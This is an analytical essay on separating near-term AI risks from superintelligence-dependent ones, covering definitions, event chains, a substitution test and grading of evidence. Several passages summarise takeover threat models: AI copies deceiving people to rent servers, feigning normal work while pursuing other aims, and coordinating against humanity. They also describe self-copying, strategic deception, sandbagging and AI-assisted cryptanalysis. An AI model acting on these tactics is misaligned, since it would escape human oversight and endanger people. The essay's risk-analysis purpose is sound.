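# Separating near-term AI risks from risks that depend on superintelligence, and what evidence would change the split

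## What is being separated, and what the words mean

People usually sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into two groups. The first includes harms that AI already causes or will soon cause, such as fraud, biased decisions and fake videos. The second includes disasters, up to human extinction, that many people expect only from a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at nearly everything. Sorting risks this way is harder than it may seem because the two groups differ in several ways at once.

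Two cases near the extremes show the difference. In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, posted a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. It showed Talarico writing "let there be six genders" in a Bible with crayons, according to The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*. Six months earlier the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had released an 85-second deepfake of Talarico reading out his real old tweets and adding admiring comments. There is no evidence that he ever made those comments, Dale (2026) reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*. A digital forensics specialist told Dale that most people would not immediately know the video was fake.

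The other case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot win it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent human disempowerment" for one such outcome, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over where civilization goes and any realistic way to restore it, though people may still be alive and even prosperous. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, and the concern rests on arguments about what future systems could and would do.

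Hardly anyone would put these two risks in the same class. But most risks fall somewhere between them, and how we classify those depends heavily on how we define the terms.

### Superintelligence and AGI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some researchers dispute that the idea is coherent. A chess program does not meet Bostrom's definition because it greatly exceeds humans in only one domain. Seth Baum (2016), who researches global catastrophes, gives general readers a looser definition, a computer that is smarter than humans across "a wide range" of cognitive domains. The best current models arguably meet Baum's definition already, but they do not meet Bostrom's. Bostrom's is safer for sorting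 risks because arguments about AI takeover tend to depend on an AI that people cannot outwit in any domain that matters.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, and roughly means an AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and note that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Since then, people have used it as shorthand for many kinds of highly capable system.

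Much of the difficulty is deciding which humans the AI has to match, and at what. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues propose ten somewhat different faculties and would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses the standard of an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

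The same system can pass one of these tests and fail another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's Greg Brockman believed AGI had arrived. In November, Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which beats GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks, and called it "almost" AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to one source of such disagreements. A test like that of Hendrycks and colleagues requires parity across the whole range of abilities, so a system with one deep gap fails it.

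Today's models have gaps of this kind, and researchers call their abilities "jagged". In autumn 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reported. Fable 5.2 coordinated more than a thousand copies of itself and other sub-agents to build a working operating system in eight days, yet it scored 51.4% on a benchmark of business workflows, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. When Mollick asked the same model for original academic research, it found a clever way to study the effect of registration fees on new companies, but its paper ran to 182 pages because it answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything.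 Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing a newer OpenAI model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Abilities are uneven partly because developers can train a model much more effectively where a computer can check the answer, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

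This unevenness makes the boundary of superintelligence hard to place. Under a definition that covers virtually all domains, a system with one serious weakness is not superintelligent, however far ahead it is elsewhere. But a particular disaster may not require the missing ability. An AI that could break into computer networks better than any human team would be dangerous even if it had poor taste in poetry. Conversely, a system that proves theorems nobody else can prove might still lack the judgment to carry a long plan through. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, in December 2025, Mollick raised the possibility that AI could become superhuman in many fields and never quite cover everything humans do. In that case there may be no clear date on which superintelligence arrives. When sorting risks, it is more useful to ask which abilities a given disaster requires, and how close present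 systems are to having them, than to wait for agreement on the label.

### Two camps

The division of AI risks into two groups grew out of a dispute among researchers. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the two sides "futurists", who think attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term, and "presentists", who think it should go to existing and near-term AI.

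Baum traces the futurists back to the early days of AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines and far surpass human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and the presentist outlook became common among them. The dispute intensified in the 2010s, after rapid progress in machine learning and the publication of Bostrom's book. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence a distraction from discrimination already present in algorithms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

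According to Baum, many futurists start with a kind of impact, lasting change in the course of civilization, and ask whether AI could cause it, while presentists start with current AI and ask how it affects society.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake. They argued that policies, research directions and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape what happens much later, so anyone worried about the distant future has reason to care about them. People working on today's problems could in turn use the forecasting and contingency planning that people focused on long-term concerns had developed.

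The dispute continued after the call. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, still described researchers and regulators as struggling to keep both kinds of risk in mind. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the risks into "observable" and "speculative", and classes the misalignment of a superintelligence (its pursuit of objectives its developers did not intend) as speculative.

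### Four differences under one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the ways in which researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the two words mixed four separate things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with current AI or with much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society come at once or reach far into the future.
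- **Certainty:** whether people understand the issue fairly well or have to speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether the concern covers harms of every size or mainly the very largest.

Each of these is a matter of degree. They are also partly independent, which the two labels hide. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite an AI policy guide that defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. A problem that arrives in eight years through slightly better AI fits neither definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this middle ground, including the many ways AI could advance while still far short of superintelligence.

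Mixing the dimensions also leads people to answer claims that nobody made. In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni set out to rebut Bostrom's warning about superintelligence by asking fellow researchers when they expected it to arrive. About two thirds (67.5%) chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

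Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Bostrom had never said superintelligence was close. In his book, Bostrom writes that an imminent breakthrough is "no part of the argument". Stuart Russell was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, which asked about timing but not danger. In Bostrom's own survey of highly cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

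Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time. Timing matters to that question, since a danger fifty years off leaves more time to prepare than one five years off, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. People still confuse the two questions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on both sides of the AI risk debate, records some who treat a distant or uncertain date as grounds for giving existential risk a low priority.

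### Three classes from two questions

To avoid these confusions, sorting has to start with the end point, which is the outcome a risk claim is about, including its scale and duration. "AI threatens elections" doesn't state an end point, but "A fabricated video of a candidate reaches voters" does, and that has happened. "Fabricated videos change who wins a national election" states a different end point, which the Talarico videos do not establish because their effect on votes is unclear. Stating the end point specifies how extreme the harm is and how far it reaches. It also separates very large harms from existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse or loss of humanity's control over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that even civilization-scale damage is not existential if people survive and can recover.

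Once the end point is fixed, a harm can be classified by whether it has already occurred and whether any necessary step towards it requires a superintelligence. This gives three classes rather than four, because no AI yet meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so no harm that requires one can have occurred.

| Class | Has the harm occurred? | Does a necessary step need superintelligence? | Example of an end point |
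|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk | Yes, with documentation | No | A deepfake of a candidate reaches voters |
| Intermediate risk | No | No | An AI failure in a power or water system kills many people |
| Superintelligence-dependent risk | No | Yes | A takeover that only a superintelligence could carry out |

The middle category covers risks that could come from present or moderately better AI, including an AI that reached AGI and went no further.

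Dividing risks into near and far, or into observable and speculative, leaves no good place for this middle class. For example, University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* warns that accidents could cause huge loss of life as operators build machine learning into critical infrastructure. Such an accident could happen soon, since it would take only a badly tested system in the wrong place, not great intelligence. If nobody has yet documented an accident on that scale, the risk can't be called "observed", but grouping it with machine takeover would make even less sense.

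Biased algorithms raise the opposite problem, because the harm is present and its effects may be permanent. Courts, employers and lenders can already use biased scoring systems that harm the people they mark down. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether such injustices could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and the Cambridge essay suggests that bias, together with unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies, could lock in far more extreme inequality worldwide. "Near-term" correctly describes the technology but doesn't indicate how long the damage lasts. Under the three classes, biased decisions are an observed risk, while permanent entrenchment of inequality is an intermediate one, since it needs no superintelligence and nobody has shown that it has happened.

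A risk's class is therefore no measure of how bad or how likely it is. It records what has happened and what sort of machine the rest would take, and it can change as either does. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. State the end point, with its scale and permanence.
2. Check whether that exact outcome has already occurred and whether anyone has documented it. If so, the risk is observed.
3. If not, write out the chain of events that would lead there, and mark the steps it cannot do without.
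4. For each of those steps, ask whether present or moderately better AI could carry it out. If only a superintelligence could manage one of them, the risk is superintelligence-dependent; otherwise it is intermediate.
5. Grade the evidence for each step, and list the premises, the claims of fact or theory that must be true for the chain to hold.
6. Write down in advance what evidence would move the risk to another class.

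## Writing a risk as a chain of events and finding the steps that need superintelligence

People can argue about whether a risk needs superintelligence when they disagree about only one event in the story. Someone who thinks an AI cyberattack could end civilization may have a detailed idea of how the AI would break into a power grid, but almost no idea why nobody would ever restore power. Writing the story as a chain of events, one per line, makes gaps like this easy to see.

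### From the initiating event to the end point

A chain is easiest to write starting from its end point, which determines how much the chain has to explain. For the largest risks, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets out three permanent end points: human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse, and human disempowerment. Extinction means that no humans remain, so a disaster that killed billions of people but left survivors would not count. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that people survive but can never regain the capacities that a viable future needs, though these don't have to include today's institutions or technology.

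An argument that an attack could destroy the world's major institutions doesn't automatically show that it could cause human extinction. Such an attack would still leave people alive all over the globe, some of whom depend very little on infrastructure. Anyone claiming extinction would need to explain what killed them too.

With the end point fixed, write down what would start the process and every change between there and the end. The paper's own example begins with dangerous activity involving an AI. That activity has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and a catastrophe on the scale of civilization follows. Even then the chain is incomplete, because people must also fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. (Disempowerment could come about with no disaster at all, if people gradually handed over decisions and lost the means to take them back.)

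It helps to list, next to each transition, the safeguard that would have to fail. If an AI has objectives its developers did not intend, testing might reveal the problem, limited permissions might keep the AI from doing much, and the company or a regulator might block its release. Harm follows only if each of these safeguards fails or is bypassed. But when a criminal asks an AI for help and gets it, the AI is following its instructions, so training it to follow instructions better offers no protection. The safeguards to list in that case are limits on who can use the AI and on what it will help with.

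Safeguards can also fail together. A power company might count its backup control room, repair crews and phone network as separate protections, yet all of them may need electricity from the same grid. It therefore helps to record what each safeguard depends on. Even a strong safeguard does not rule out the outcome, because another chain of events may bypass it and lead to the same result.

Each transition in the chain needs its own evidence, and evidence for one does not support the whole chain. For example, researchers have built mathematical models of interdependent networks in which a failure in one network brings down another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that applying such a model to real infrastructure requires evidence about how that infrastructure is connected and protected, and that the model provides no evidence that a society could never recover. Permanence is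 especially hard to establish. Even twenty years without a working grid wouldn't prove that a country could never have one again.

At this stage the chain needs no probabilities, and multiplying them along it raises problems of its own.

### The substitution test

Once the chain is on paper, go through it and ask of each step whether something short of a superintelligence could do the same job. Four substitutes are worth trying:

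- many copies of a human-level AI working together
- a system that far exceeds humans in one field but not in others
- an AI to which people have given authority over an important system
- people who use AI as a tool

If any of these substitutes could carry out the step, alone or in combination, the step does not require superintelligence.

A substitute for superintelligence must get past the same safeguard, at the same scale, in the time the chain of events allows. A criminal gang with a good AI model might be able to break into one power company, but that doesn't show it could break into two hundred in one night.

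Passing the test also doesn't show how likely a step is. An AI can be dangerous without being better than humans at everything, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this does not show that present or moderately capable AI could cause an existential outcome. Showing that would still require a credible chain of events leading all the way to that outcome.

### Many copies of a human-level AI

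*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes in 2022, is the best-known attempt to show that AI could take over without superintelligence. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He sets aside why AIs would try this and assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity.

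Karnofsky summarises earlier arguments that relied on an AI with what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". Such an AI could hack into software across the world, manipulate people, make plans better than any human could imagine, and design cheap weapons able to overpower armies. Karnofsky finds this plausible but thinks the danger doesn't depend on it. In his version, each AI is about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer, and the AIs' advantage comes from how many of them there are.

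The numbers arise because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates both amounts for a future AI able to do roughly the intellectual work of a human. He supposes that such a system arrives around 2036, takes about 10^30 operations to train, and takes about 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time. The computation used to train the system could therefore run some 300 million copies of it for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number of copies could then grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and do research on how to fit more copies onto the hardware they had.

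Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers, but doubts that this would stop them. The AIs could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent property and servers for them. They could also appear to work normally on a company's machines while doing something else. A fairly small amount of safe computing space could then house enough AIs to develop weapons and infiltrate computer systems elsewhere.

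He doesn't expect a balance of power to help either. If many companies and governments have their own AIs, but the AIs side with each other, the total power on each side is what matters. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only work on tasks that AI could already do. A year later, according to a summary in its *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. The later estimate covers the whole world's supply,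 so one developer is unlikely to have Karnofsky's 300 million copies of a frontier model soon. But Karnofsky was writing about 2036, and the world's supply is already within a factor of ten of his number.

The quality of the copies is more doubtful than their quantity. If a system can't do a step, a hundred million copies of it are not obviously better at that step than one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

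Even copies that matched a skilled human would face a further problem, and I think it is the best objection to counting them.

 

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that extra workers only help if someone can divide the work into useful parts, coordinate it and combine the results. No number of engineers could double the speed at which a factory builds robots in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

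Trammell is writing about research, not takeover, and part of the argument favours Karnofsky. Copies can start with identical knowledge and share everything they learn, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. But the objection also applies to takeover, which would involve some work that copies can do in parallel and some that has to be done in sequence. A million copies can approach a million potential human allies at the same time. Developing a new weapon, however, means building something, testing it and waiting for the result. More copies do little to shorten that wait, which gives people time to notice.

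So many AI agents are a good substitute for greater intelligence only where a step splits into parts that can run in parallel. To help find the limit of this substitution, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents start to duplicate work.

Some people might call 300 million coordinated copies a superintelligence, and Bostrom's book does describe a collective form of superintelligence made up of many lesser minds. To sort the risk, it is better to write down what the step requires than to argue about the word. The step might require "several hundred million human-level copies, working together against people, on servers that people can't shut down". Someone can check each part of that description, and no part requires a single system that outclasses every human.

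### Exceptional skill in one field

A result from July 2026 shows why human experts' failure at a step is poor evidence that the step needs superintelligence.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for checking that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and was a candidate for a US government standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years, over two rounds of the selection process. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model had found a weakness that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher who worked with the model had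 a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme. Its designers still withdrew it from the selection process because the longer keys it now needs would make it too inefficient to compete.

Calling this attack superhuman would overstate it. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. A human reached similar results later the same week. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's reading of the work, describes the attack as a thorough application of well-known tools and says it isn't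 yet "super-intelligent cryptanalysis".

Expert-level ability is enough for the substitution test, though. Suppose a chain includes the step "the AI finds a flaw that years of expert review have missed". A model with obvious weaknesses in other areas has now done that, so the step does not need superintelligence.

The HAWK attack is less informative about steps that an AI can't rehearse. Anyone can confirm the attack in a few hours by running it against a weakened version of the scheme. The same model improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher, but nobody can run that attack in practice. Anthropic needed two researchers and nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Many steps in a takeover story are even harder to check in advance. An AI can't try a plan to deceive a government a thousand times and keep the version that works, so skill at codebreaking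 is weak evidence of skill at deceiving governments.

### Authority and human users

Some steps need very little intelligence if people have already given an AI the power to carry them out. A program that recommends which power lines to disconnect can cause a blackout only if an operator accepts bad advice, but if the program has permission to disconnect the lines itself, a simple error could be enough. When a chain includes a step such as "the AI seizes control of the grid", a useful test is to replace it with "the operators put the AI in charge of the grid" and check whether the later steps still follow.

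What the AI can actually do matters here, and that may be more than its written permissions allow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns against relying too much on human approval. A reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to judge a recommendation offers little protection, and an operator who can't run the service without the AI may hesitate to switch it off. Still, an AI has only the authority people have given it, and they can often take it back, so authority is a better substitute for superintelligence in the early steps of a chain than in a step that has to last forever.

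People who use AI can supply most of what it lacks, including the intention to do harm, the ability to enter buildings and handle equipment, and help when it gets stuck. Researchers measure the AI's contribution as uplift, which is how much more successful a person is with the AI than with other available tools. A chain with a human attacker does not require misalignment either, because the AI can do exactly what the attacker asks. The main limit is motive, since many people want to extort money from a hospital but very few want a permanent collapse that would also ruin them.

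### One cyberattack, three end points

"AI cyberattack" is a good example to work through because people use the phrase for outcomes of very different sizes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class a regional power outage as a local risk and an attack that cripples a nation's critical infrastructure as a catastrophic risk, from which people can recover. They put existential risks, from which people could not recover, in a separate level.

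The table follows one chain to three possible end points: an outage at one hospital, a national blackout lasting weeks, and a permanent collapse of civilization. Each larger end point adds steps to the chain.

| Transition | Safeguard that would have to fail | Possible substitute for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets into a hospital's network | Software updates, passwords, staff training | People using AI |
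| Systems that patients depend on stop working for days | Separation of critical systems, backups, paper procedures | People using AI |
| **End point: one hospital's outage** | | |
| Attackers reach the control systems of many power companies | Separation of control systems from the internet, monitoring | Many copies; a system with exceptional hacking skill |
| Failures spread across the country | Automatic protection, spare capacity | An AI with authority over the grid; a skilled team using AI |
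| Operators can't restore power for weeks | Manual control, restart plans, spare equipment | Many copies that keep attacking; a skilled team using AI |
| **End point: a long national blackout** | | |
| The damage spreads to essential services worldwide | Separate grids, different equipment, help from unaffected countries | Many copies, if the work divides well enough |
| Survivors never rebuild, anywhere | Knowledge, tools, surviving communities, time | None that clearly works |
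| **End point: permanent collapse** | | |

No step in the hospital outage needs superintelligence, since criminals have shut down hospital computers for years without help from AI. The outage counts as an observed AI risk if someone has documented a real attack of this kind in which AI did part of the work. Otherwise, it is an intermediate risk.

A long national blackout is much harder to bring about. The attackers would have to break into many companies and then defeat engineers who can operate equipment by hand. Copies of a human-level AI would help with the break-ins because they could work on different companies at the same time. The outage could also worsen itself, since power failures disrupt the communications that repair crews need to restore power. None of these steps requires an AI that exceeds humans in virtually every domain. If no AI-enabled attack has yet caused such a blackout,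 the risk is intermediate.

Permanent collapse requires a different kind of step, in which something stops every surviving community from ever rebuilding, including those that reconnect their equipment by hand and keep it off the internet. Even an enormous attack isn't enough, because attacks end and people start repairing things. A highly capable hacking system can do little to a machine with no connection, and an AI with authority over the old grid has no authority over a new one. Human attackers would have to keep going for generations while living in the ruins themselves. Many copies of a human-level AI would need working computers and electricity, which the attack has just destroyed, unless they had secured their own supply beforehand.

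On this analysis, permanent collapse through a cyberattack is a superintelligence-dependent risk, because anything that could defeat every attempt at recovery would have to outwit people everywhere and indefinitely. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's argument might reply that a large population of human-level AIs, with its own power stations and weapons, could keep humanity from recovering. That would make the risk intermediate, although the cyberattack would then be only the start of a war. Someone else might argue that civilization is so fragile that a long enough worldwide blackout would permanently destroy it without any further attack. In that case superintelligence would not be needed either, but the claim requires strong evidence about how societies recover, and Grey and Segerie note that researchers have put the probability of an irrecoverable collapse extremely low.

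## Grading the evidence for each step

Two people can agree on every step of a chain and still disagree about the risk, because one relies on a police report and the other on a thought experiment. So the next task is to record the kind and quality of evidence for each step.

### Five kinds of evidence

For sorting risks, evidence is stronger the closer it comes to the step happening in the real world. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest, using a hypothetical step in which an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network without human help.

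| Kind of evidence | What it could look like for this step | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | Investigators trace a real break-in to an agent | How often this happens |
| Field data | A security company logs agents' attempts at a thousand hospitals | Whether better agents would do better |
| Controlled experiment | Researchers let agents attack a copy of a hospital's network | Whether a real hospital would be as easy |
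| Extrapolated trend | Agents succeed more often each year, and someone extends the line | Whether the rise will continue |
| Theoretical argument | Someone reasons that an agent able to find software flaws could get in | Whether any real agent can do it |

One well-documented case shows that a step is possible, but a collection of cases is a poor guide to how common it is. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, relies on contributors who submit reports and volunteers who check them. In January 2025 it held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), so a harm that no journalist writes about will probably be missing. Such records can also disagree with expert opinion. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, and experts choose the list by vote. *Incident-Data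 Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared that ranking with publicly reported incidents and found agreement of about 0.20, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, with a margin of error that included zero. The experts may be wrong, or companies may not disclose the most important incidents.

Field data cover systems in ordinary use, including the times when nothing went wrong, so they can give a failure rate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites a medical study of over 300,000 real interactions in which models that had done well on standard tests still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. But field data describe today's users, models and safeguards, and AI companies keep much of the data private.

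An experiment can show cause and effect. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for this kind of mismatch, in which test results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and in some experiments they have deliberately done worse than they could, a behaviour called sandbagging.

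Trends can help predict the future, but only if they continue. The cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and if that continues, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Even if this forecast is right, it only covers spending. Using it as evidence about cyberattacks on hospitals would also require showing how spending more on training improves models' hacking skill.

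Theory is the only kind of evidence that can directly address systems nobody has built. In 2021, for example, Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals one could give a certain kind of idealised learning agent, the best strategy is to keep its options open, which they call seeking power. The proof is sound, but it concerns agents that pursue their goals optimally, and someone still has to show that real systems resemble them.

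*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides evidence into seven categories, including expert judgment. The table here has no separate row for expert judgment because an expert's opinion about a risk is only as good as what it rests on, which can be graded directly.

### Scoring a single study

The order above is only a first guide, since a careful experiment can be stronger evidence than a vague news story. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed set of questions for judging a particular study. It grades 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape its developers' control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to new machines. The method works for most experiments on what AI can do.

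The grader starts with a claim, such as "near-future AI can copy itself without help", and then scores the study on three kinds of validity. Uuk and colleagues took these from work by Salaudeen and colleagues.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has some self-knowledge or because its training data included the questions. A good study defines the property precisely and rules out other explanations. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that people who evaluate AI have paid little attention to construct validity, although it is central to the science of measurement.

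Content validity is how fully a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. To copy itself to a new machine, an AI might have to steal its own files, rent a server, install itself and avoid notice. A study that tested only the installation would miss most of these steps.

External validity is whether the result would hold elsewhere. The grader checks whether the researchers used several models and realistic conditions, whether they picked out the most striking examples, and whether the models might have detected the test.

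On each of the three, a study can score "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". The grader also notes the direction of the evidence, for or against the claim. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a grade:

| Scores | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| At least one "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| No "insufficient", at least two "caution" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
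| No "insufficient", at least two "reasonable" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

The rules are strict. Each of three kinds of validity gets one of three scores, and of the 27 possible combinations, 19 lead to "speculative" and only four lead to the top grade.

Further rules combine the studies of one property into a single grade. The property is highly plausible if at least one study earned that grade and no study graded above "speculative" points the other way. It is weakly plausible if the best evidence is weakly plausible and most of the evidence points in that direction. The same rules apply in reverse to evidence against the property. The property is speculative if every study is speculative, or if studies of similar quality contradict each other in roughly equal numbers.

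### A constructed example

Suppose researchers test whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer and keep running there. They give four models from three developers 50 attempts each in a simulated network, changing the layout every time. An attempt counts as a success only if the copy still answers questions after the researchers delete the original. The agents succeed in 60 of the 200 attempts.

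Construct validity is "reasonable", because the researchers defined success precisely and the changing layouts make a memorised solution unlikely. Content validity gets a "caution", because the agents had to carry out the whole move but never had to pay for a server or hide from a security team. External validity also gets a "caution", because the choice of models is good but the network was artificial and nobody checked whether the agents recognised the test. With one "reasonable", two "cautions" and evidence in favour, the study is weakly plausible evidence that AI can copy itself.

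Small changes to the study would change its grade. If the researchers added simulated payments and simulated security staff, content validity could rise to "reasonable". The study would then be highly plausible evidence, even though it took place in a simulation, because this top grade needs only two "reasonable" scores and external validity can stay at "caution". If the researchers had used a single model in a single unchanging network, external validity would probably be insufficient and the study would be speculative.

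Suppose a second team runs an equally good study with harder obstacles, and every agent fails. That study is weakly implausible evidence, and the two together make the property speculative. A third study with a positive result would make it two positive studies against one negative. The rules don't specify how large a majority has to be, so the grader must decide. In one case, Uuk and colleagues accepted a three-to-two majority that included the best study in their review.

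### A grade is not a probability

The grade measures how far one can trust the study and whether its evidence counts for or against the step. It doesn't depend on how often the agents succeeded, so the study in the example would still have been "weakly plausible" if they had succeeded 190 times out of 200.

"Weakly plausible" means that there is little evidence for a step, and Uuk and colleagues say explicitly that it does not mean "unlikely". Before anyone has tried to pick a new lock, there is little evidence that a burglar could open it, but the lock may still be easy to pick. Because the grades aren't probabilities, they can't be multiplied along a chain, and the step with the worst grade isn't necessarily the most likely to fail. Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", but only as a summary of the state of the evidence. They didn't calculate an overall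 grade from the eight properties, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine.

### Problems with the method

Three of the authors scored every study separately and settled differences by majority vote. All three agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on all but one of the rest. Their agreement was only 0.24 out of 1 on a standard measure that corrects for chance, but 0.67 on another designed for lopsided data. They also had access to assessments written by AI models, so their scores may not have been fully independent.

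Graders gave the middle score, "proceed with caution", in 78.7% of all individual ratings. When they use the middle score that often, most studies end up with a weakly positive or weakly negative grade, and the method does little to separate a fairly good study from a fairly bad one.

Uuk and colleagues also worked out how stricter or more generous grading would change the results. With stricter grading, five of the eight properties dropped from weakly plausible to speculative. With more generous grading, two rose to highly plausible, and one changed direction. They did not try different rules for combining the scores, and they chose studies partly by influence, which probably favoured striking positive results over null ones.

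A bigger problem is that the grade loses information once a study gets a single "insufficient". If agents copy themselves in one very artificial study and all fail to in another, equally artificial one, both studies are graded "speculative", although only the first gives a reason to look further. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and advise readers to look at the direction of the evidence even when the grade is speculative.

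The label can also hide how studies make up for each other's faults. A realistic study with a vague definition and a precise study in an unrealistic setting would both be labelled speculative, and so would the property, even if the studies pointed in the same direction and shared no faults. It is therefore better to record the direction and all three scores next to each step ("for; reasonable, caution, insufficient") and treat the label as shorthand.

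### When better evidence can't arrive in time
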